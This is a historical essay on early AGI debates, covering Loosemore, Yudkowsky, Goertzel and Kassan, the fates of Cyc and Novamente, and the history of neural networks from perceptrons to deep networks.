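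Critics attacked Loosemore's more sweeping statements. In April 2008 he listed four features that the parts of a system can have: memory, development over time, individual identity and nonlinearity (effects out of proportion to their causes). He wrote that nobody understood any natural or engineered system whose parts interacted in all four ways. One member of the AGI list answered that plenty of AI programs had all four and worked roughly as their designers intended, and that Google's vast network of computers arguably did too. By this critic's account, Loosemore then restricted the claim to powerful AGI, without saying how large a system had to be for the claim to apply. Another objection was that the halting problem doesn't stop people from writing useful software. Loosemore replied that his argument rested on observation rather than unprovability. Wherever people had looked, he said,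 certain kinds of tangled mechanism had produced unanalysable behaviour.

### Yudkowsky's challenge

Loosemore's main opponent in 2005 was Yudkowsky, who judged any mind by the standard of Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian reasoner gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it by a fixed mathematical rule as evidence comes in. Evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

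Yudkowsky later described this rule to the journalist John Horgan as "a kind of Second Law of Thermodynamics for cognition" (*AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*). In 2005 he had compared it to a measure of aerodynamic lift, which doesn't tell anyone how to build an aeroplane but is probably necessary for building one.

Loosemore accused the Bayesians of confusing a formula that roughly describes a system with the mechanism inside it. He compared them to the followers of Ptolemy, who explained the planets' paths with epicycles, which are circles moving on other circles, and added more whenever the observations didn't fit. Yudkowsky offered a bet that if Loosemore named three subtleties of real intelligence, Yudkowsky could probably describe how AIXI would handle them with infinite computing power. AIXI is a mathematical ideal, impossible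 to run on a real computer, that considers every program that might be producing what it observes, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the best expected result. Loosemore replied that the Ptolemaic astronomers could have offered the same bet if they had an infinite number of epicycles, and they would still have been wrong about how planets move.

Loosemore quoted Yudkowsky's answer in a message the next day. Yudkowsky now asked for only one subtlety, and said that the comparison missed the point. He argued that ellipses are better than epicycles because they are simpler, and would be better even if they took too much computation to use. An astronomer who had to use epicycles instead would choose better ones if they knew that the planets really moved in ellipses. Similarly, he thought, people whose programs could only approximate Bayesian reasoning should know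 what they were approximating.

Loosemore refused to name a subtlety. He said he had never claimed that an infinitely large Bayesian computer would be unable to handle some situation, and that he objected only to finite machines. Yudkowsky hoped to get Bayesian behaviour from the whole system by putting Bayesian mechanisms into its parts, but Loosemore said a complex system whose parts and whole were so alike would be "an utter freak". He challenged the Bayesians to show him a working program that formed its own increasingly abstract concepts in areas far from its original programming, without any mechanism likely to make it complex.

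Yudkowsky's bet was a poor answer to this argument. Knowing what a reasoner could do with infinite computing power gives little indication of which mechanisms will work in a real one, and Yudkowsky's own comparison with lift conceded that a standard is not a design. But he made a good point about ellipses, and Loosemore had no real answer to it. Even if there is only enough computing power for epicycles, it still helps to know about ellipses. Loosemore had shown that the Bayesian standard was not enough to build a mind, which Yudkowsky had already said, but had not shown that it was useless.

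Yudkowsky also kept asking what complexity theory predicted about intelligence, and he never got a good answer. A few weeks earlier Phil Goetz, another member of SL4, had suggested three predictions, including one about how many goals of each level of importance a mind would have. Yudkowsky called them the first interesting, falsifiable statements he had heard on the subject and asked where they came from. Goetz (2005) replied, "I just made them up," in *Re: Terms of debate for Complex Systems Issues*. Loosemore said that a "massive body of evidence" made a Bayesian mind very unlikely to work, but he described the evidence only in general terms. In a 2007 essay quoted in *Emergence Spirals*, Yudkowsky complained that calling a phenomenon emergent leaves it just as mysterious. That is a fair criticism of people who say that intelligence simply emerges, but Loosemore used emergence as a reason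 to distrust other people's designs.

The best reply from Yudkowsky's side was Michael Wilson's *RE: Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?* (2005). Wilson agreed that the brain was a complex system, and he thought that someone with enough computing power, neuroscience or luck could build an AI by "emergence". But he thought this was a terrible idea, because the result would probably be hostile to human goals. The Singularity Institute wanted to guarantee that an AI's goals would stay within certain limits, which didn't require predicting everything the AI would think or do. Wilson believed that a designer could restrict how the parts interacted so that a combination of rational parts was itself rational, while the system remained complex in other ways.

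This answers the charge that a Bayesian mind would be a freak, because designers can sometimes arrange for one chosen property to carry over from the parts to the whole. But Wilson admitted that he had no working demonstration, only his opinion that it was feasible. He and Loosemore disagreed much more about whether people should build AGI without a transparent design than about whether they could. Loosemore thought absolute guarantees of safety were impossible for a complex mind, and that looking for them was a waste of time.

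### Whether a mind can tune itself

Goertzel accepted that an AGI would be complex and that nobody could adjust all its settings from outside, but he argued that it could adjust itself. One component could tune a slightly more complex one, a still simpler component could tune the first, and so on. James Ratcliff, an AGI list member who agreed with Goertzel, quoted the exchange in a message. In it, Goertzel admitted that his argument was only conceptual and that Novamente was not literally built this way, though he said it relied on the same principle in many places.

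In reply, Loosemore asked him to imagine a program that stores a number with every statement to show how true it is, such as 0.9 for "I like cats". He asked him to suppose that keeping these numbers up to date becomes unmanageable as the program grows, and that the only minds that work don't store such numbers. In those minds, a truth value is something one can calculate from outside by examining many connected symbols. The program would then have to redesign itself, because adjusting the stored numbers would never make it stop using them.

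Ratcliff reasonably objected that the alternative design would need tuning too, and that nobody had shown whether either kind could grow to the size needed. Loosemore had described how self-tuning would fail if his two suppositions were true, but without working systems to compare, neither man could show how likely those suppositions were.

### Fifty years of failure

Loosemore thought the history of AI supported him. If complexity was the problem and researchers ignored it, they would start one approach after another, make progress in specific areas and never manage to join the pieces together. They could always tell themselves that the problem was harder than they had thought. He said this was exactly what had happened for fifty years.

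His theory does predict this, but so do several others. The computers may have been far too slow, as several researchers argued at the time. Programs may have had too little information to learn from. Few people were working on general intelligence in any case, and the ones who were may have had bad ideas for quite ordinary reasons. Landgrebe and Smith would also expect every project to fail. In Bayesian terms, evidence changes the odds between two explanations by the ratio of the probabilities that they gave it. If Loosemore's theory made fifty years of failure 95% likely, and slow computers made it 90% likely, the ratio is

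$$\frac{0.95}{0.90} \approx 1.06$$

and someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would now give his theory about 51%. These probabilities are only an illustration, but the result will be much the same for any rival explanation that also made failure nearly certain.

The more specific prediction, that programs would start well and then stall, is not much better, because a program for an intractable problem on a slow computer will also handle small cases well and large ones badly. Telling the two explanations apart would require seeing what happened when computers became much faster. If slowness was the obstacle, some fairly simple methods should start to work, while if Loosemore was right, designs that built the orderliness of thought into the parts should keep failing on any hardware. These outcomes are compatible, and to a large extent both occurred.

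### What trained networks show

The programs that eventually made the most progress were neural networks, whose inner workings nobody designed in detail. Engineers choose how to arrange the units, what data to use and what rule adjusts the connections during training, but not what each unit will represent. A large language model contains billions of numbers, most of which mean nothing on their own, and no programmer wrote a definition of a chair into it.

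Neural networks bear out a large part of what Loosemore had said. Each unit does some simple arithmetic, yet the network as a whole can hold a conversation or prove a theorem, which nobody deduced from the arithmetic. Engineers find out what a network can do by training and testing it, and much of their progress comes from trying many variations, as he had recommended. A language model also resembles the second program in his reply to Goertzel, since it stores no explicit truth value beside each statement. He would not have been astonished, because the framework he proposed in 2013 for studying the mind was a generalised form of connectionism, the tradition to which neural networks belong.

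But his pessimism about finding the right mechanisms was wrong. He thought that builders who did not stay close to the human mind would have to search almost blindly. Training is a search, but the program's errors guide it. After each batch of examples, the program calculates how a slight change to each connection would affect its total error, then shifts all of them a little in the direction that reduces it. This works even if nobody knows why any particular connection matters.

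Loosemore showed, at best, that people can't deduce the behaviour of the whole from the parts. They may still be able to improve the whole by adjusting the parts, provided that small adjustments usually have small effects that a program can measure. The Game of Life was a misleading example because a cell can't be changed slightly, and changing a single cell can destroy a glider gun. Goertzel was closer to the truth about tuning, although the method that worked was much simpler than his ladder of components. Loosemore's warning about redesign still has some force, because training adjusts the connections within an arrangement that people have usually chosen and have changed several times.

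Neural networks resemble the brain only loosely, so they don't fit well into Loosemore's third option, which asked builders to stay as close to human cognition as they could. The original idea came from neurons, but nobody arranged the units of a language model by studying how people think. Today's networks may still get stuck at some higher level, but they have already gone far beyond the few well-organised pieces of knowledge on which he expected programs to stall.

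He was right about guarantees, since nobody can yet be certain how a large network will behave in every situation. This was also Wilson's reason for not wanting anyone to build an AI this way.

### Kassan and the worm

Peter Kassan, a computer scientist, was far more pessimistic than Loosemore. He argued in the magazine *Skeptic* in 2006 that human-level AI was receding into the future "like the mirage it is". He was responding partly to Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, who in March 2005 had announced a company that would use neuroscience to achieve human-level AI. Kassan asked whether anyone had yet modeled the brain of any animal, however simple.

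The obvious nervous system to model first was that of *C. elegans*, a worm with just over 300 neurons and about 7,000 connections between them. Biologists had studied the worm for about forty years and had mapped its whole nervous system. But the map showed only which neurons were connected, and Kassan reported that nobody had turned it into a working computer model. By his figures, the human cortex has 30 billion neurons, 100 million times as many as the worm, and about a thousand trillion connections. He estimated that each connection would take at least ten thousand numbers to describe, whereas a connection in an artificial network takes only one.

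This was a strong argument against expecting to copy a human brain soon. It counts against human-level AI only if AI has to copy the brain, and Rapaport later questioned a similar assumption in Landgrebe and Smith. Deep Blue's designers beat the world chess champion without modeling any nervous system, and engineers built large language models without first understanding the worm's nervous system.

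Kassan's estimate of the programming involved is also flawed. He assumed one line of code for each connection in the cortex, which made the program 25 million times as long as Microsoft Windows, with about 20 trillion mistakes at normal error rates. He noticed that the program might be fairly short, with nearly all the complexity in the data, but he called the distinction "unimportant". It matters a great deal, because a programmer can write one routine that handles every connection, and training can supply the numbers. His error rates come from code that people write by hand.

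(He also miscounted the connections in the small networks of his day. For one with three layers of 64 units, he put the maximum at about 17 million, and it is really about 12,000. The mistake worked against him, because it made artificial networks look closer to the brain than they were.)

He also thought that networks were impossible to test. Even a grid of 8 by 8 black or white squares can show more than 18 quintillion different pictures, too many for anyone to try. But engineers don't test a word processor on every possible document either. They test a sample and accept that they will miss some rare failures. That is a serious drawback for a program that has to be safe, but it doesn't prevent anyone from building an intelligent one.

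Only part of Kassan's case depended on copying the brain. He also argued separately against robots and against programs that manipulate symbols by rules. His argument against such programs used an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which a committee refuses a group a parade permit "because they feared violence". Readers take "they" to mean the committee, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", readers take it to mean the group. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a program can't choose correctly without knowing a good deal about committees and parades, and Kassan thought the knowledge required might be unlimited. He was right that grammar was not enough, but he assumed that a program would need to consult a special store of such knowledge. Large language models, which now handle sentences like these easily, learned it from ordinary text.

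Kassan ended by comparing AI to flight. Fifty years after the Wright brothers flew in 1903, there were jets and passenger airlines, and pilots had broken the sound barrier. After fifty years of AI, he wrote, there were only "promises and failures". But his count for flight starts with a working machine, while his count for AI starts with a proposal for a summer research project. A fairer starting point for flight would be 1799, when George Cayley sketched an aeroplane with fixed wings and a separate means of propulsion, and fifty years after that nobody had made a powered flight with a person on board.

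## The record of particular projects: Cyc and Novamente

Kassan judged AI as a whole by its first fifty years. Individual projects are easier to judge, because their builders often wrote down what they expected to achieve and by when. Two that came up in the debate were Cyc, the hand-built database of common-sense knowledge that Finney had called a massive failure, and Novamente, which Goertzel was on the mailing lists to defend.

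### Priming the pump

Douglas Lenat left a post at Stanford to build Cyc, which he started in 1984. He had already written two programs that invented new concepts by applying rules of thumb. The first, AM, began with 115 ideas from set theory and about 250 rules, and arrived at the prime numbers before it stopped producing interesting results. The second, Eurisko, could also change its own rules. Lenat used it to design fleets that won a war-game tournament two years running (he gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 win), but it eventually stalled too. He concluded that people avoid getting stuck this way by drawing analogies from a vast stock of ordinary knowledge, and that a program would need the same stock.

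He also thought that people would have to type it in. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, explained why with sentences much like Kassan's later one about the parade permit. For example, a program that lacks some facts about boxes and pens can't tell which kind of pen a box might be in, so it can't get those facts by reading. Lenat saw the same difficulty with learning in general, which he said "occurs at the fringe of what one already knows". He planned to "prime the pump" with about a million facts entered by hand, after which the program would collect more for itself from the mid-1990s.

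Cyc's facts were ones that encyclopedias leave out because every reader already knows them. Examples are that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. The staff wrote each fact in a formal language based on logic so that the program could combine them, which saved a great deal of typing. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations. One statement that occupations rarely overlap, together with a thousand simple ones such as "Surgeons are doctors", replaced a million statements like "Surgeons are rarely masons".

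Nearly all these statements have exceptions. For example, people can usually see each other's noses, but not in total darkness. Lenat's team therefore tied each statement to a context and treated it as true only by default. At first they also gave each one a numerical degree of certainty, but this became unmanageable once dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. The later version of the program collected arguments for and against a conclusion and compared them.

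By 1995 Cyc held about a million statements, which had taken a person-century of work. Lenat wrote that he had begun with "little chance of success". Now that Cyc was nearing completion, he had very high hopes that it would understand language and learn within the next ten years.

### Finney's audit

After Finney's message of 9 June 2002, another member of the Extropians list asked whether "massive failure" was Finney's own opinion of Cyc or the newspapers'. It was Finney's own, and he defended it the next day by comparing the goals in two of Lenat's articles, from 1990 and 1995, with the results.

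In the 1990 article, Lenat asked how his team could avoid finding out in 1994 that its assumptions had been wrong. He proposed getting other people to use the system, and listed joint projects with the companies NCR, Bellcore and Apple and with several academic groups. Finney found none that was still in use. The 1995 article added a long list of possible applications, including better web searches, more accurate speech recognition and more believable characters in computer games. It also proposed a spelling checker that would detect that "sock" should be "dock" in a sentence about someone resting bare toes on a warm wooden "sock". Seven years later, Finney wrote that none of these applications existed, except possibly as a toy or a pilot program. Around 1990, Lenat was still promising that by 1995 Cyc would be able to learn by reading, a goal Finney considered as distant as ever.

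He was a little hard on the 1995 list of applications. Lenat had said that work on most of them had not begun. He expected it would be a decade before Cyc could help check the content of documents, and early in the next century before it could fill out rough drafts, so neither was overdue in 2002. The missed date for reading was much more serious, because the whole plan depended on Cyc learning that way. If people still had to type everything in, the first million facts had not made that possible.

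Finney's best evidence came from Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist who visited the project in 1994 and published a report, which Finney had summarised for the mailing list in June 2001. Pratt had heard an enthusiastic presentation by Lenat and had prepared common-sense questions, almost none of which Cyc could answer. Cyc contained the fact that bread is food, but nothing to show that bread isn't a drink. It contained the facts that lack of food causes hunger and that people can die of starvation, but didn't connect hunger with starvation. It had the relative sizes of the planets but not their actual sizes, and the fact that the Earth has an atmosphere but not that the sky is blue. Finney's impression was that a right answer depended on whether somebody had entered that particular fact.

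The statement about occupations settled many questions at once. A single statement that food and drink are normally different things would have done the same for the question about bread and thousands like it. Nobody had added it in ten years of work, which suggests how hard it is for people to notice what they take for granted, even when noticing it is their job.

Finney's 2001 message also discussed a result in Cyc's favour, which he left out of the audit. In July 1998 the Pentagon gave the teams behind Cyc and a dozen other systems 300 pages of data to enter, then asked complicated questions about strategy. According to Cyc's makers, it scored more than all the others combined. Finney thought this fitted with what Pratt had seen, because Cyc was good at combining facts once its trainers had supplied all the relevant ones, whereas common sense has to work without that preparation. His explanation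 is sensible, but it also means he went too far in 2002 when he wrote that Cyc had not shown itself to be useful.

By his figures, Cyc's knowledge base had grown about threefold since Pratt's visit. He doubted that the growth would have made much difference, and he knew of no later public evaluation that could settle the question. Still, he did not think it had been foolish to try. When another member suggested that, if Cyc succeeded, other researchers would have to explain why they hadn't helped, he replied that people who always knew which project would work "wouldn't need to do science in the way we do".

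### How Cyc ended

Finney's verdict held up. In 2001 Lenat hoped that volunteers on the internet would help bring Cyc to 100 million facts by 2007, about as many as he thought a person has. Two decades later it had about 30 million. He declared the project more or less done in 2016. MIT Technology Review reported that year, in *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*, that a company called Lucid was looking for customers for it. One existing user was the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors could ask in English for patients who had developed an infection after a certain heart procedure. The program was supposed to explain why it chose each patient.

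Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought that giving computers common sense was a central problem for AI and wanted outsiders to evaluate Cyc properly. But in *Evaluating CYC*, Davis (2016) reported that AI researchers on the whole regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure". Many who worked on representing knowledge in programs shared this view, and they used almost anything else when they needed a store of facts. He also noted that Cyc's customers had kept paying for thirty years and so must have been reasonably satisfied, although outsiders couldn't tell with what. Four years later, in *Question templates in the CycIC training set*, Davis (2020) went through a large set of test questions generated from Cyc. He thought they mostly showed an enormous system of categories and "a random collection of inference techniques".

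Liu, in *Cyc*, estimates that the project took 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years over four decades, and finds no evidence that the system ever had general intelligence. Cyc also never learned to read. Turning its formulas into stiff English had been fairly easy, but turning ordinary English into formulas remained so difficult that people still checked every new statement by hand. Lenat, who died on 31 August 2023 (Erdem, *Douglas B. Lenat*, 2023), accepted near the end of his life that language models were often better at this than Cyc, and he hoped to combine the two.

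Language models also undermined Lenat's original argument. Around January 2023, people in a forum thread called *AI humor of the day* discussed ChatGPT's answers to Pratt's old questions. One was amused that it said San Francisco is not west of New York. Another mistook the answers for Cyc's and thought them "pretty impressive" for 1994. ChatGPT made silly mistakes, but it had learned from text without anyone first typing in a million facts. Lenat had argued in 1995 that statistics about which words occur together could not settle what "pen" meant in a sentence. He was probably right about the simple statistics of the time, but he took this as a reason to give up on learning from text until people had entered enough knowledge by hand.

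### Novamente's design

Goertzel wanted to build what he called an artificial baby, which would learn everything from its own experience instead of having common sense typed in. In a talk, Goertzel (2007) described how the program controlled a humanlike figure in a simulated three-dimensional world, while a teacher controlled another figure and could also type messages to the program. The lessons were still very simple, such as playing fetch and remembering that a hidden object still exists. Goertzel estimated that the software was perhaps 40% complete. His team had worked on it in their spare time since 2001, and three people had only recently begun to work on it full-time.

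Nason (2007), in *Ben Goertzel*, interviewed him that October about what was inside. Goertzel regarded a mind as a collection of patterns that can recognise patterns in itself and in the world, especially patterns in what its own actions bring about. The design relied on three main methods:

- Probabilistic Logic Networks drew conclusions from uncertain statements. Given that most birds fly and that a certain animal is probably a bird, it would estimate how likely the animal was to fly.
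- MOSES wrote small programs to meet a specification. It was an evolutionary algorithm that used statistics about what the best candidates had in common to produce the next batch.
- Economic attention allocation decided which pieces of knowledge and which procedures deserved the computer's time.

Goertzel thought that any of these methods could in principle produce a thinking machine by itself, but that none would ever do so on a real computer because of *combinatorial explosion*, the runaway growth that makes a problem intractable. He proposed having the methods pass parts of a problem to one another. For example, MOSES could help the logic engine discard lines of inference that were unlikely to be useful.

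He said that this would prevent the explosion except in "very, very large and complex problems". The exception was a weakness, because the program was meant to become a scientist. The full explanation was in a 350-page manuscript that he had not decided whether to publish, so most outsiders could not check it. Asked why Novamente would succeed where others had failed, he answered that "we got the AGI design right" and that he knew of nobody else who had. But more than half of the software was still unwritten at the start of that year, so he could not have confirmed this by testing.

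### Generic methods and general intelligence

Yudkowsky had raised a more basic objection five years earlier, in an argument with Goertzel on SL4. He distinguished generic methods, which can be applied to any problem, from general intelligence. He considered evolution, searching through a tree of possibilities and neural networks all generic. They would usually solve only a tiny fraction of a problem's special cases, and AI researchers would then mistake this for solving the whole problem. Goertzel replied that such methods did have a kind of general intelligence but used too many resources, and that human brains got far more out of the same space and time.

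Yudkowsky (2002), in *Patterns and intelligence*, traced this disagreement to their definitions of a pattern. Let $c(X)$ be the size of the smallest program that produces $X$. For Goertzel, $Y$ is a pattern in $X$ if $Y$ is similar to $X$ and

$$c(Y) < c(X)$$

so a pattern is a simpler representation of something. Yudkowsky wanted it to be a cheaper one. For him, $Y$ is a pattern in $X$ if it is a useful approximation to $X$ and takes less computation to produce. A very short program can play perfect chess by following every possible line of play to the end, but it would never finish its first move. It is an excellent pattern by Goertzel's definition and a worthless one by Yudkowsky's.

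Yudkowsky's own example was the match between Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue. He wrote that Kasparov considered about 1.8 moves a second and Deep Blue 2 billion (the actual figure was closer to 200 million), yet they played about equally well. Kasparov's method was enormously more complicated than Deep Blue's, but it made chess a far more manageable problem. Yudkowsky wanted to measure general intelligence in the same way, by asking how much easier a method or a body of knowledge makes a wide range of other problems.

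This is a better test than simplicity for anyone who has to run the program. It also applied directly to Novamente, which Yudkowsky thought was meant to increase the amount of pattern it contained. A program could keep finding shorter descriptions of things and get no better at solving problems. But Goertzel had conceded the point about resources from the start, and had proposed combining three methods to deal with it. Yudkowsky had not shown that this scheme would fail, and only building it could show that.

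His distinction is still useful, although neural networks turned out to be a poor example. The procedure for training a network is generic, since it can be run on almost any data. But a network trained on a huge amount of text makes many new problems easier, and so does well on his own test of generality.

### Waser's holes

Mark Waser, a sympathetic member of the AGI list who had read Novamente's detailed design, made some of the sharpest criticisms of it. He firmly believed that somebody could build an AGI on top of it, and he thought it was a very good system for discovering patterns in large amounts of data, but he said the rest had "huge 'a miracle happens here' holes". For instance, Goertzel had plans for reasoning by analogy but no worked-out design for it. Waser also thought the team was putting off some basic engineering, such as ensuring that knowledge would still work the same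 way as the system grew. He expected the virtual world to be either extremely useful or a large failure, because it called for a kind of learning that Novamente had never specialised in.

He added that Novamente looked so promising partly because much of the design was still undecided. People could imagine extending it to cover almost anything, but extending it in one direction would probably make it worse in another. This is a good warning about unfinished projects in general. Loosemore agreed, and argued further that the gaps in the design were symptoms of the complexity problem, so assigning a researcher to each one separately would not be enough.

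In his 2007 talk, Goertzel acknowledged in general terms that designs like his might fail because "maybe we're not smart enough". He said that copying the brain was safer, because it would obviously work once somebody had mapped what the brain does, but he preferred his own route because it might be much faster.

### The forecasts and what came of them

In the talk, Goertzel guessed that AGI by way of the brain would take until around 2040. He thought the computer-science route could quite possibly produce powerful AGI by 2020 if there were a concerted effort to fund it, and he said that date was not quite arbitrary. He thought Novamente might even do it in five years if it got enough funding and everything went right. By October he was telling Nason that a Singularity by 2015 was "not an absurdity" and that one by 2020 should be clearly achievable if people concentrated on it.

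Goertzel missed both dates, but strictly speaking neither forecast failed, because he never received the large sums he had asked for. A forecast that depends on funding that may not come is very hard to refute and easy to renew. By 2020 the work had moved to OpenCog, a free software project that took over some of Novamente's central methods. That year, in Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?*, Goertzel expected human-level AGI in five to twenty years. He thought it fairly probable that his own company could achieve it in five to seven, given reasonable funding for a new version called OpenCog Hyperon. His estimate for a funded project in 2007 had been similar, at about five years.

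In the 2020 interview, Goertzel also predicted, without any conditions, that deep neural networks would stop making much progress fairly soon. Google and OpenAI had plenty of money, but he thought they were spending it on "intellectual dead ends". Within a few years, their programs could write software and discuss almost any subject, which brought them much closer to what he had wanted from Novamente than anything his own projects had made.

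By 2026 neither Novamente nor OpenCog had produced a program with anything like human-level general intelligence. The practical results Goertzel could cite in 2007 were narrow. Parts of Novamente had gone into software for biology and language processing, and the customers included the US National Institutes of Health and an army intelligence command. He said these customers needed fairly simple tools, and none had wanted to pay for a system that could understand itself. Cyc's makers had much the same experience. Lenat estimated in 2005 that perhaps half of the company's funding supported work in the direction it needed to go.

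### What a failed project shows

Cyc's failure is strong evidence against Cyc's design. Lenat had four decades, a large staff and steady funding, and he chose the goals himself. Novamente's failure is weaker evidence, because a sound design might also have failed with three full-time programmers. Suppose that someone originally gave each design a 10% chance of being sound. (Lenat, in a saying that Erdem quotes, recommended taking any 2 to 10% chance of dramatically changing the world.) Suppose also that a sound version of Cyc would have had an 80% chance of succeeding with the resources it got, and a sound Novamente only 20%. After the failures, the chance that Cyc's design was sound is

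$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.20}{0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.90} \approx 0.02$$

and the chance for Novamente's is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90} \approx 0.08$$

These figures are invented, but they illustrate that when a project fails for lack of money, the failure doesn't refute its design or make the design more likely to work. Someone who thought Novamente unlikely to succeed in 2002 had no reason to rate its chances higher in 2020.

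One project's failure is evidence against another only to the extent that the same cause would affect both. Cyc got stuck because people had to supply the knowledge and kept leaving things out. A team with a better formal language might have got further, but it would have had the same problem. Novamente also used logic, but it was supposed to learn its facts, so Cyc's failure is much weaker evidence against it. It is almost no evidence against a method that doesn't use hand-written facts, especially one that nobody has yet tried on a large scale.

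McCarthy (2004), the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, asked in a talk that March whether we would ever reach human-level AI, and answered "Sure". He saw nothing people can do that computers can't be made to do. He said it might take five years or five hundred. Much of the field had turned since the 1970s to industrial uses with limited goals. He doubted that much of this work was on any path to human-level AI, and noted that the researchers didn't claim it was. His position was close to Finney's, but he was one of the field's founders and had spent decades trying to express common sense in logic.

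He illustrated the difficulty with an old puzzle about finding the height of a building with a barometer. The intended solution is to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom. But one could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, lower it on a string, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in return for the answer. The everyday knowledge that might be relevant is endless, so a list of facts prepared in advance is unlikely to cover it all, as Pratt had found when he asked about bread.

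McCarthy then asked whether computers a thousand times faster, more axioms of the same kind in Cyc, or bigger neural nets would be enough for human-level AI. He thought not, and that fundamental new ideas would most likely be necessary. He had good evidence about the axioms, because Lenat's team had been adding them for twenty years. He had less evidence about bigger neural nets, because nobody had yet trained one on a large share of everything that people have written.

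## Neural networks, the approach that most of the debaters discounted

McCarthy doubted bigger neural nets, and few people on the mailing lists expected much of neural networks either. The best-known argument against them was by then 35 years old. It came from Minsky, who had built a small network out of vacuum tubes as a student, and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert, a mathematician.

### The proof of 1969

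Their target was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had introduced in 1958. Newspapers reported that the US Navy, which paid for the work, expected perceptrons to one day walk, talk and be conscious of their own existence. In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above some threshold and 0 otherwise. Whenever the output is wrong, Rosenblatt's rule for finding the weights shifts each one a little in the direction that would have made it right. If any set of weights gives the right output for every example, this rule will eventually find one.

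In their book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert showed that for some simple jobs there are no such weights. The smallest example is exclusive-or, which should give 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and otherwise 0. Call the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and the threshold $t$. With both inputs at 0 the total is 0, which must not exceed $t$. Going through the other three cases in the same way gives four conditions:

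$$0 \le t, \qquad w_1 > t, \qquad w_2 > t, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le t$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2t$. Since $t$ is not negative, $2t \geq t$, so $w_1 + w_2 > t$, which contradicts the last condition. Training therefore cannot find values of $w_1$, $w_2$ and $t$ that meet all the conditions.

The book also covered perceptrons with many more than two inputs. For example, it proved that a perceptron whose detectors each take input from only a few points of a picture can't determine whether a drawn figure is all in one piece.

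An extra layer of units solves exclusive-or. One unit detects whether at least one input is on (the inputs add up to more than 0.5), and another detects whether both are (they add up to more than 1.5). A final unit subtracts the second result from the first and outputs 1 if the difference is more than 0.5.

| Inputs | At least one on | Both on | Difference | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
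| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The proof doesn't apply here because it concerns a single weighted sum of the original inputs, and the final unit adds up something else. This was already known in 1969. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of such units could compute any logical function, and Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* dates the multi-layer perceptron to 1967. The networks were hard to train because Rosenblatt's rule compares a unit's output with the right answer, and nobody knew the right answer for a unit in the middle.

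In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert proved a theorem about one-layer networks. Their "intuitive judgment" was that adding layers would be sterile, but they called the question an important research problem. Many readers remembered the theorem and forgot its limited scope. Work on networks shrank for more than a decade, though historians disagree about how much the book contributed.

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that the middle layers could be trained after all. They replaced the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight made a small change in the output. The program could then work backwards from the final error and calculate how much each weight had contributed to it. Others had found this method earlier without attracting much notice. Rumelhart and his colleagues made exclusive-or one of their first tests of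 the method, and it worked.

### Minsky's verdict in 2003

By 2000 neural networks had gone out of fashion again, even at Neural Information Processing Systems, a leading conference named after them. Its organisers pointed out that year that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. Patrice Simard and two colleagues at Microsoft repeated the remark in a 2003 paper. Their own neural network misread only 0.4% of a standard set of handwritten digits, the best result anyone had reported. They achieved this partly by adding many stretched and bent copies of the training images.

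Minsky's own opinion appears in a Usenet discussion, *"father" of A.I. bashes kids*, which rick++ (2003) started after *Wired* reported Minsky's complaints about the field. A long reply dated 14 May 2003 was posted under Minsky's name from his MIT address. It is almost certainly genuine, although Usenet senders were easy to forge. Its writer greets another member as an old acquaintance and describes what he had told the reporter, and the opinions are ones Minsky had held for years.

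He found fault with nearly every approach. Expert systems, he said, had no common sense. Cyc was the one serious attempt to supply it, but still could not compete with a child of two or three. Logic was too precise for reasoning by analogy, and the people building robots had mostly wasted their students' time. "Baby machines", which like Goertzel's were meant to learn from experience, had started with inadequate ways of learning. "You cannot teach algebra to a cat," he wrote. He grouped neural networks with programs that evolve by mutation and selection, and said that these "have often solved interesting problems, but have never reached high intellectual levels".

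That was a fair description of neural networks in 2003, though the grouping was odd, since most networks by then learned from calculated corrections rather than random mutation. Minsky's explanation was that nobody had designed them to examine what they had done and change their methods accordingly.

Minsky was right that this ability matters. Around 2024, companies began training language models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The models often check a step, find a mistake and try something else, and this training made them much better at mathematics and programming. But the engineers mainly rewarded correct final answers, and much of the checking developed during training without anyone designing a part for reflection. Minsky, like most of the people he was criticising, had assumed that a missing ability had to be designed in.

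### Data, faster chips and more layers

The network that changed most researchers' minds was a fairly old design, a larger relative of the ones Yann LeCun had trained to read handwritten postcodes in the late 1980s. But Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs. This took less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games, which can do many simple calculations at once. In 2012 they entered the network in a contest to sort photographs from ImageNet into a thousand categories. The right category was missing from its five best guesses 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the next best entry. They wrote that they could expect better results just by waiting for faster cards and larger collections of pictures.

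Their network had eight layers. Adding many more made results worse at first, partly because the corrections became hard to pass back through so many layers. In 2015 a team at Microsoft had each group of layers add its output to its input instead of replacing the input. This small change let the team train a network with 152 layers.

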